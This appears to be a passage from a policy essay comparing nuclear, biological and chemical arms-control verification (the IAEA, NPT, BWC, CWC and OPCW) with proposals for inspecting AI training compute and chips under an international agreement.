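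The agency first discovered that it had powers it wasn't using, such as swiping surfaces for traces of nuclear material. In 1997 it adopted a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol reports on more of its nuclear activities, including mines and centrifuge manufacture, and inspectors can ask to visit almost any location. But each state must accept it separately, and many have not. Even where the protocol is in force, the agency can be slow to reach a conclusion. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the protocol in force.

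Besides Iraq, Baker lists Iran, Libya and Syria among the states that built secret facilities that ordinary IAEA safeguards did not reveal. Afina and Lewis are therefore too generous in calling the agency's record "extraordinarily successful" with the exception of Iraq. Accounting for nuclear material at declared sites has worked much better, and Baker knows of no state that has even tried to divert a significant quantity from one. The Additional Protocol has no known major failure either, but few states have tested it.

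IAEA inspectors did their job in North Korea. Their first inspections in the 1990s showed that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. Despite the years of diplomacy that followed, North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons.

### Iran and the 2026 review conference

Iran is now the agency's hardest case. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and inspectors have not returned to them. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the quarter before the November 2026 board meeting. Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of which is close to weapons grade.

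The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where Iran's enrichment plant at Isfahan is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began.

Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access. By then, a second war, which began in February 2026, had brought more strikes on nuclear facilities. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). This is a harsher form of the transparency-security trade-off of 1946. Whether or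 not Iran's declarations helped the attackers, other governments can see that safeguards did not protect its sites.

The dispute also contributed to the failure of the NPT review conference in May 2026. The United States insisted that the final document name Iran as a country that must never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded facilities. It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes each failure to a single regional issue. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, sees wider divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The members still affirmed their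 support for the treaty.

### Who wants an "IAEA for AI"

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA as a precedent before the US Senate in May 2023. That month he also co-wrote the OpenAI founders' proposal for an authority over projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment.

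Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested an agency that would monitor unsafe projects, alongside a joint research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. UN Secretary-General António Guterres raised the idea at the Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. He wanted a body that would both help countries benefit from AI and monitor its risks, which is closest to what the IAEA does.

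OpenAI's version would have powers that the IAEA lacks. The IAEA can report that a state's accounts of its nuclear material are wrong, but it can't forbid a country to build a reactor or switch one on. That power belongs to national regulators. According to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), Altman has also proposed an AI counterpart to one of them, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A campaigner who wants an agency to stop dangerous training runs is therefore asking for an international licensing authority, and the IAEA's history offers little evidence that states would accept one.

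### Chips as the new uranium

An AI inspectorate would need something to count, and compute is the usual candidate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and co-authors, argues that compute is suitable because large collections of chips are detectable, suppliers can deny chips to a buyer, officials can count them, and a few companies dominate their production. The AI Frontiers essay by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, which is sceptical of the nuclear comparison, names the main companies. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them using machines from the Dutch company ASML, on which it depends.

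Baker, who did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, considers a treaty that would require chips in large data centres to carry a built-in mechanism, such as an activity log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Inspectors would check that the chips were where their owners said and that the mechanism was intact. They could then use the logs to see whether a training run had followed the rules.

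Baker compares the likely objections with ones that nuclear negotiators overcame:

- **Secrecy.** Data centres hold valuable software, and states may not want to reveal where they are. But the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. Under New START, inspectors counted warheads beneath soft covers that hid their design.
- **Cost.** Rough estimates put the direct cost of inspecting large data centres at or below what states accept for nuclear safeguards. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022.
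- **Lack of precedent.** The strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. Governments could begin with a limited system and extend it when they became more willing.

The argument depends on engineers developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing what runs on them, and on governments setting up an initial system that they could easily strengthen. Baker calls these preparations "tall orders". The engineering is the greater uncertainty, since the comparison with nuclear inspection holds only if it succeeds. Baker leaves aside whether states would want such a treaty, but thinks they would currently accept lower verification costs for AI than for nuclear weapons.

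### A threshold that keeps moving

The compute needed for a given AI capability falls as programmers find better methods, so inspectors could count every chip and still misjudge what AI systems the chips could produce. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics, and the IAEA can use the same 8 kg threshold every year.

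Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and a treaty requires inspection of every training run of that size. The last row of the table is based on an assumed rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each chip, which is plausible for a 2023 data-centre chip.

| | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium in one significant quantity | 8 kg | 8 kg | 8 kg |
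| Operations needed for the same AI capability | 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Chips needed to train it in 100 days | 29,000 | 4,800 | 800 |

If the threshold stays at 10²⁶ operations, a developer could build the dangerous system a year later with a sixth of the compute and not have to report it. The treaty would still cover larger training runs, but it would no longer control the capability that the parties had agreed was dangerous. Slower progress would only delay this, since even a threefold improvement in efficiency each year would cut the compute required to a ninth in two years.

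Baker suggests that the parties could lower the threshold to keep up, which would mean reducing it by about 14% a month. The IAEA's experience suggests that a technical body should have the power to make these changes, because reforms that needed ratification in each country took years longer than those that a majority vote could adopt. States would then be agreeing to rules they had not yet seen. Inspectors would also have to cover many more sites, and ever smaller ones, so Baker's favourable cost estimate might not hold.

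Another option is to regulate capability directly. One of Baker's examples is a rule that training must stop if a model reaches a set level of skill at cyberattacks. This avoids having to keep revising a compute threshold, but inspectors would still need a way to find smaller training runs.

### The case against the nuclear model

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the system around the IAEA is essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. Smugglers have already brought large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. If slightly older open models are good enough for most business and military uses, a state may not need many restricted chips. They add that a country gains enormously from even one crude nuclear bomb, while the value of AI rises gradually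 with its quality, so there is no single point at which a state acquires AI.

Klyman and Piliero accept that chips resemble enriched uranium in one respect, since nobody can train an advanced model without them. Their main concern is that anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it, and can cheaply remove its safeguards, whereas moving reactors or centrifuges across a border is hard to hide. They would rather limit conduct, as the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea did by requiring warning of dangerous manoeuvres. A similar rule could require notice of large training runs.

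Afina and Lewis make the more practical objection that IAEA methods would not work for AI, because inspectors can detect tiny traces of plutonium and enriched uranium but software leaves nothing comparable. This is convincing for finished models, but less so for large data centres, which inspectors could find by other means. Afina and Lewis also wrote in June 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, but their technical objection doesn't depend on that judgement.

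In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (roughly, "Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"), published in Peking University's journal of international politics, Su and Jia (2025) identify two errors. One is to compare AI with nuclear technology because both are "disruptive". This shows only that each stood out from the other technologies of its time. A nuclear regulator knows what the danger is but not where it is, whereas nobody can reliably foresee either with AI. The other is to treat US-Chinese competition as a new Cold War. The American and Soviet blocs barely traded with each other, while the United States and China depend on each other economically, and many other states and companies matter too.

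Su and Jia also warn that talk of an NPT for AI could speed up a race. The NPT recognized only countries that had tested a device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. A government that expects a similar cut-off for AI has a reason to get ahead before the rules are fixed. An agreement that applied the same limits to every party would avoid this problem, but it would not much resemble the NPT.

Most of these objections count against trying to keep AI from spreading. They are weaker against a narrow agreement to inspect very large training runs, though such an agreement would lose much of its value as smaller runs became dangerous.

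### What Röhrlich corrects

Both sides of this debate tend to simplify nuclear history. Klyman and Piliero, for instance, see a clear line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology but none in AI. Röhrlich replies that most proliferation crises have been disputes about where that line is, which governments settled through political, legal and technical negotiation. Iran fits her account well, because the NPT does not forbid enrichment, and Iran and its opponents have argued for two decades about how much of it is peaceful. The lack of an obvious line in AI is therefore a weaker objection than it seems, although negotiators would have to draw one for a technology with far more uses.

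Röhrlich also rejects the idea that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought they couldn't prevent it, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to create. Baker dates the start of serious negotiations to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. This history weakens the argument that AI governance must wait for a comparable disaster, but it doesn't support the hope that an early warning will be enough.

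The IAEA offered governments reactors and expertise, and they accepted inspection as part of the arrangement. They adopted safeguards they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones available. An AI agency modeled on the IAEA would have less to offer its members if it only inspected.

### Why so few states built the bomb

Inspection explains only part of the NPT's success. After India's test, the CIA judged that ten more countries had the means and motive to follow. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did so, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons. Robichaud argues that most governments weighed the pros and cons of the bomb and decided against it. He credits sanctions and the threat of attack, as well as the alliances and export controls cited in other accounts. He gives perhaps the most weight to the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons, which Maas also emphasises.

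Robichaud finds this encouraging for AI. He writes that weak rules can become stronger, and that regulators should look for choke points, of which compute is the most likely. But he notes that building the stronger system took about three decades, and alarms such as India's nuclear test and Iraq's secret programme.

Giving up nuclear weapons was an easier choice for governments than giving up advanced AI would be. A country could give up the bomb and still have nuclear power, often with foreign help, and an ally might promise to defend it. Giving up advanced AI would also mean losing its civilian benefits, and nobody has yet offered an equivalent guarantee of defense in return.

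## The biological weapons ban without inspectors and the chemical weapons ban with them

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 each ban a whole class of weapon for every member, unlike the NPT, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons. Only the CWC has inspectors. Writers on AI often cite the two treaties together because germs and poisons, like AI models, come out of ordinary civilian research and industry.

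### A ban on four pages

Members of the BWC promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, and to destroy any they have or convert them to peaceful use. They may keep germs and toxins for peaceful purposes such as vaccine research, in amounts that fit the purpose. The treaty has fifteen articles according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), but fourteen according to Clapham and Hotchkiss (2025), *Preventing spread of chemical weapons in an era of rapid technological change*. None creates an inspectorate. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

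The United States did not press for inspectors. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the country was already getting rid of its stocks. American officials expected Moscow to refuse inspection. They also did not much fear a Soviet biological attack, and Nixon told an aide, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its secret weapons work. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Biopreparat programme ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people. It produced anthrax and smallpox in huge quantities and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and no foreign government had the right to inspect the site.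 The programme's scale became clear only after two of its scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

Some Soviet biologists later said that intelligence officers had told them the Americans were probably cheating too, since a treaty without verification would otherwise be pointless. The lack of inspectors hid the Soviet violation and left the United States unable to prove that it was complying.

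In 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for international limits on AI by the end of 2026, cited the BWC as proof that rivals can cooperate at the height of the Cold War. A reader objected that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty almost at once. The campaigners replied that they knew this and had called for verification and enforcement because of it, and that an IAEA for AI would help. But the BWC shows only that rivals can agree on a text when doing so requires them to give up little. It offers no evidence that they will let inspectors in, which is the difficult part of the campaign's proposal. The campaign also overstated the tension at the time, since 1972 was a year of détente and SALT I followed within weeks.

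### The protocol that failed in 2001

In the 1990s BWC members began drafting a protocol to add the inspections the treaty lacked. It would have created an organisation to make regular visits to declared facilities and investigate suspect ones. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the talks stopped.

Wasil and colleagues give two American reasons for refusing inspections. Inspections would expose companies' proprietary information, and they would not work, because a cheat could still hide its efforts, as Ambassador Donald Mahley put it, "in legitimately undeclared facilities". Washington's two objections were consistent but very hard to answer together, because wider access would have caught more cheats but also exposed more secrets. Members were also quarrelling over biodefence and export controls, according to Daley (2026) in *Proving the Negative*, and the negotiation was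 already in trouble when the American refusal ended it.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have relied since 1987 on unverified annual reports about their own laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. In 2022 they put verification back on the agenda and set up a working group that decides by consensus. Progress has been slow. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that have objected in recent sessions, and reports that the United States questioned the term "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

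By the end of August 2026, delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5% of the group's report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned them that without a final agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that the last session opened on 7 December with an appeal for consensus from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. The draft would create one body to review new science and another to organise assistance, but it would leave verification to further discussion, so even full agreement would not introduce inspections.

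Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks critics underrate the Biological Weapons Convention. Biological weapons have not become widespread in the past half-century, and he gives the convention a major part of the credit. He may be right, but many states would have seen little use for such weapons anyway, and without inspectors it is hard to know how many have kept their promise.

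### How the chemical convention works

An earlier ban on gas had failed partly because of its wording. In 1899 governments outlawed projectiles that spread poison gas, but in 1915 the German army released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the ban did not cover canisters.

The CWC avoids such gaps by defining a chemical weapon by its purpose. It counts any toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the type and quantity must also fit the permitted purpose. Under this "general purpose criterion", chlorine is legal at a waterworks but illegal in a bomb. The rule also covers poisons invented after 1993, and it applies whether or not a chemical is on the treaty's lists. Members added the Novichok nerve agents to those lists only in 2019, but using one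 as a weapon in England in 2018 was already a violation.

Inspectors can't work out where to look from a ban on purposes alone, so the convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with stricter rules for those closer to weapons. Governments must pass laws to collect information about these chemicals from their companies and declare it to the OPCW.

| Group | What it covers | Example | What a state must declare |
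|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals with almost no use except as weapons | Sarin | Nearly all production; no state may hold more than one tonne in total |
| Schedule 2 | Dangerous chemicals with limited commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | Plants above a yearly threshold of between 1 kg and 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Dangerous chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, used to make plastics | Plants making over 30 tonnes a year |
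| Other plants | Unlisted organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | Plants making over 200 tonnes a year |

OPCW inspectors make routine visits to check the declarations. Walker (2024), who worked on the talks for the British government, writes in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation* that the negotiators knew these visits could never cover every plant capable of making a weapon. They therefore added challenge inspections. A member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, at about twelve hours' notice, and the accused state cannot refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop it. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, but it must then try to show in another way that it is complying.

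The drafters also studied IAEA safeguards, although Mullen warned in a 1990 Los Alamos study, *Verification of a Chemical Weapons Convention*, that accounting for material would work less well for chemicals. The chemical industry's help was more important. Its trade associations advised negotiators in the 1980s, companies hosted trial inspections, and industry representatives met officials from dozens of countries in Canberra in 1989. The companies wanted to separate their business from chemical warfare, and they obtained strong protection for trade secrets, which the treaty covers in a separate annex. American drug companies, by contrast, opposed routine visits under the BWC protocol.

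An AI treaty could copy this division of labour by banning certain purposes outright and using a compute threshold only to decide whom to inspect. A developer who trained a model for a banned purpose with less compute than the threshold might escape inspection, but would still be breaking the law. The quantity test is harder to apply to AI. Hundreds of tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient are suspicious if a government has no factory that needs them, whereas a single copy of a model could serve almost any purpose.

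### Destruction, Syria and Russia

In July 2023 inspectors verified the destruction of the last chemical weapon in members' declared stockpiles. The work took 26 years and eliminated more than 72,000 tonnes of agents and ingredients, as Clapham and Hotchkiss recount. No other disarmament treaty has a comparable result. The CWC has 193 members, and only four countries remain outside it.

Inspectors have to stay involved to prevent a state from making weapons again. A state may convert an old weapons factory to civilian production, but the OPCW then has extensive rights to inspect it for ten years. When the first of these periods were ending, Russia objected to any further checks. In 2012 members agreed to at least one more inspection and five more years of monitoring, according to Walker. AI would need closer attention because a state could update its software as soon as the inspectors had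 left, as Lamberth and Scharre note.

Declared stockpiles also don't include every chemical weapon. In August 2026 OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Syria had never reported under Bashar al-Assad (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026)). China complains that Japan has missed its deadlines for destroying weapons it abandoned on Chinese territory (Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026)). The United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, according to Koblentz's *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026).

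Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in 2013 but continued to use chemical weapons. OPCW members suspended its rights in April 2021, but Russia protected it with vetoes in the Security Council. The dispute over Syria also kept the CWC's 2018 and 2023 review conferences from agreeing on a final declaration. Syria's chemical bombs were discovered because Assad fell and the new authorities cooperated.

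Russia is a harder case. The United States has concluded that Russian forces used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, and Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council. The OPCW at first called the evidence "insufficiently substantiated". Its laboratories later found riot-control gas, which the convention forbids in battle, in samples from the front, but the OPCW did not say who had used it. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the 2018 Novichok attack and the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026)).

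No member has ever used its right to a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, explain that such inspections go unused when a great power backs the violator. For AI they suggest automatic triggers, so that an unusual pattern of computing would start an inspection without any government having to make an accusation. This would help with detection, but it would not have helped much in Syria, where the world knew about the attacks and Russia blocked the response.

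### Was gas worth keeping?

Wasil and colleagues compare the purpose, powers, governance and record of violations of the two conventions with those of the IAEA, the START treaties and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary system of export controls. Their first lesson for AI is that verification is essential. The contrast between Biopreparat and the destroyed chemical stockpiles is good evidence for this. But governments chose which weapons to inspect, and they may have accepted inspectors for chemical weapons because those weapons were easier to give up.

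Scharre and Lamberth argue that states want a ban when a weapon seems horrible and has limited military value. They consider a ban feasible when the rule is clear, states can obey it and check on one another, and few countries need to agree. Most countries have given up chemical weapons, but nuclear states keep their far more horrible weapons because nothing else is as effective. On this view, the CWC succeeded largely because its members could do without chemical weapons. If so, a technology as useful as AI would be harder to limit.

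The view is partly right. Nixon's remark about germs shows how easily a nuclear power could give up a lesser weapon. But gas was useful. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the threat of gas alone forces soldiers into masks and protective clothing, which slow them down and worsen their aim. The superpowers also built and maintained stockpiles of tens of thousands of tonnes, which they are unlikely to have done for a useless weapon. Fear of retaliation explains some of the restraint. In the Second World War, Germany murdered people with gas on a vast scale but did not use it against enemies who could retaliate with gas. Assad used it against Syrians who had no means of retaliating in the same way.

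Limited military value also does not explain why only the chemical weapons convention has inspectors. American leaders thought biological weapons were even less useful than chemical ones. Soviet leaders evidently disagreed, but nobody could tell that they did. Low military value made it easier for governments to accept a ban, but it did not determine whether they could verify one.

### Two features that make inspection easier or harder

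The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest that the difficulty of verification depends on how easily a technology's military uses can be distinguished from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into civilian industry. When the uses are hard to tell apart, as with any dual-use equipment, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is also deeply integrated, closer inspection exposes more that has nothing to do with weapons, so verification is hardest when both problems occur together.

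Daley uses their comparison of missiles with biology and then considers AI. The table adds chemicals.

| Technology | Can an outsider recognise military use? | Integration with civilian industry |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Usually, even by satellite | Slight |
| Biology | Rarely, since the same equipment can make beer, vaccines or weapons | Deep |
| Chemicals | Often, once inspectors can take samples and compare quantities | Deep |
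| AI training clusters | The site is visible, but its use is not | Deep |

The chemical weapons ban is the encouraging precedent for advocates of AI arms control. Chemistry is as much a part of civilian industry as biology, yet governments agreed on inspections. They could agree partly because nerve agents and their ingredients are identifiable substances, and partly because chemical companies cooperated. It also helped that the Cold War was ending.

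A large AI cluster is easier to find than a secret fermenter, but inspecting one is more like inspecting a biological facility, because the same machines might run medical research, a commercial chatbot and an intelligence agency's analysis in a single week.

### When better monitoring means better spying

Daley gives the example of the United States and China agreeing to declare every training run above a certain size. To check a declaration, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. But this information would also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work, the same trade-off between transparency and security that arose in 1946.

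Daley argues that better technology can make the problem worse. An AI system that can spot a forbidden training run in a small amount of data can find other things in the same data. A series of reports containing only the words "within the limit" could still reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computers are. The inspected state must also consider what better systems might extract from the stored records in ten years. It therefore offers less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more access.

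In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each figure was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

Daley's remedy is "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state should be able to confirm what left the building. He admits that nobody has shown this to be possible against a hostile government. Arms control has a low-tech precedent at Votkinsk, where thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe. The inspectors could check for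 banned missiles at the gate without studying the whole factory. Watching the gate would not work at a data centre, because a finished model can leave through a cable. Detecting a forbidden training run would also come too late if someone had already copied the model.

### An OPCW for AI

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would model an AI inspectorate on the OPCW, mainly because of how it works with industry. They propose continuous monitoring of electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and visits to sites where something looks wrong. They acknowledge that the comparison fails on pace of change and pay. AI capabilities change within months, while the CWC's procedures from 1997 still largely work. An inspector at the OPCW or the IAEA earns $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

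The third difference they draw is weaker. They write that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. But most of the OPCW's work in industry concerns chemicals that have civilian uses, and the general purpose criterion already requires a judgement about intent. Inspectors of AI would have to make that judgement far more often and with less physical evidence.

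Wasil and colleagues also draw lessons from how the OPCW is run. The OPCW reserves some council seats in each region for the countries with the most advanced chemical industries, and a similar rule might make an AI body acceptable to the leading AI powers. It also helps members with peaceful chemistry, which gives countries a reason to join. But serious enforcement depends on the Security Council, where the United States and China, the two countries an AI treaty most needs to bind, each have a veto.

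### The agreements that nobody cites

The case for AI arms control usually rests on half a dozen famous treaties. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by oversight. In the group with the strongest oversight, an independent body checks what states report. In the second group, states report on themselves, and in the third, the agreements provide only for consultation. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, had no oversight. Governments concluded seventeen agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

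Anyone who reasons from the IAEA, the INF Treaty and the CWC is therefore relying on cases with more inspection than most. The BWC, which writers on AI tend to treat as the exception, is closer to what governments usually sign. However, the survey gives a minor nineteenth-century pact the same weight as the CWC, and it leaves out proposals that never became agreements, such as the Baruch Plan. An agreement without oversight can also still work, since states can sometimes see for themselves whether others are complying, as they could with battleship construction. They mostly can't do this with AI, so a typical treaty would leave each government guessing about the others, as the BWC did in the 1970s.
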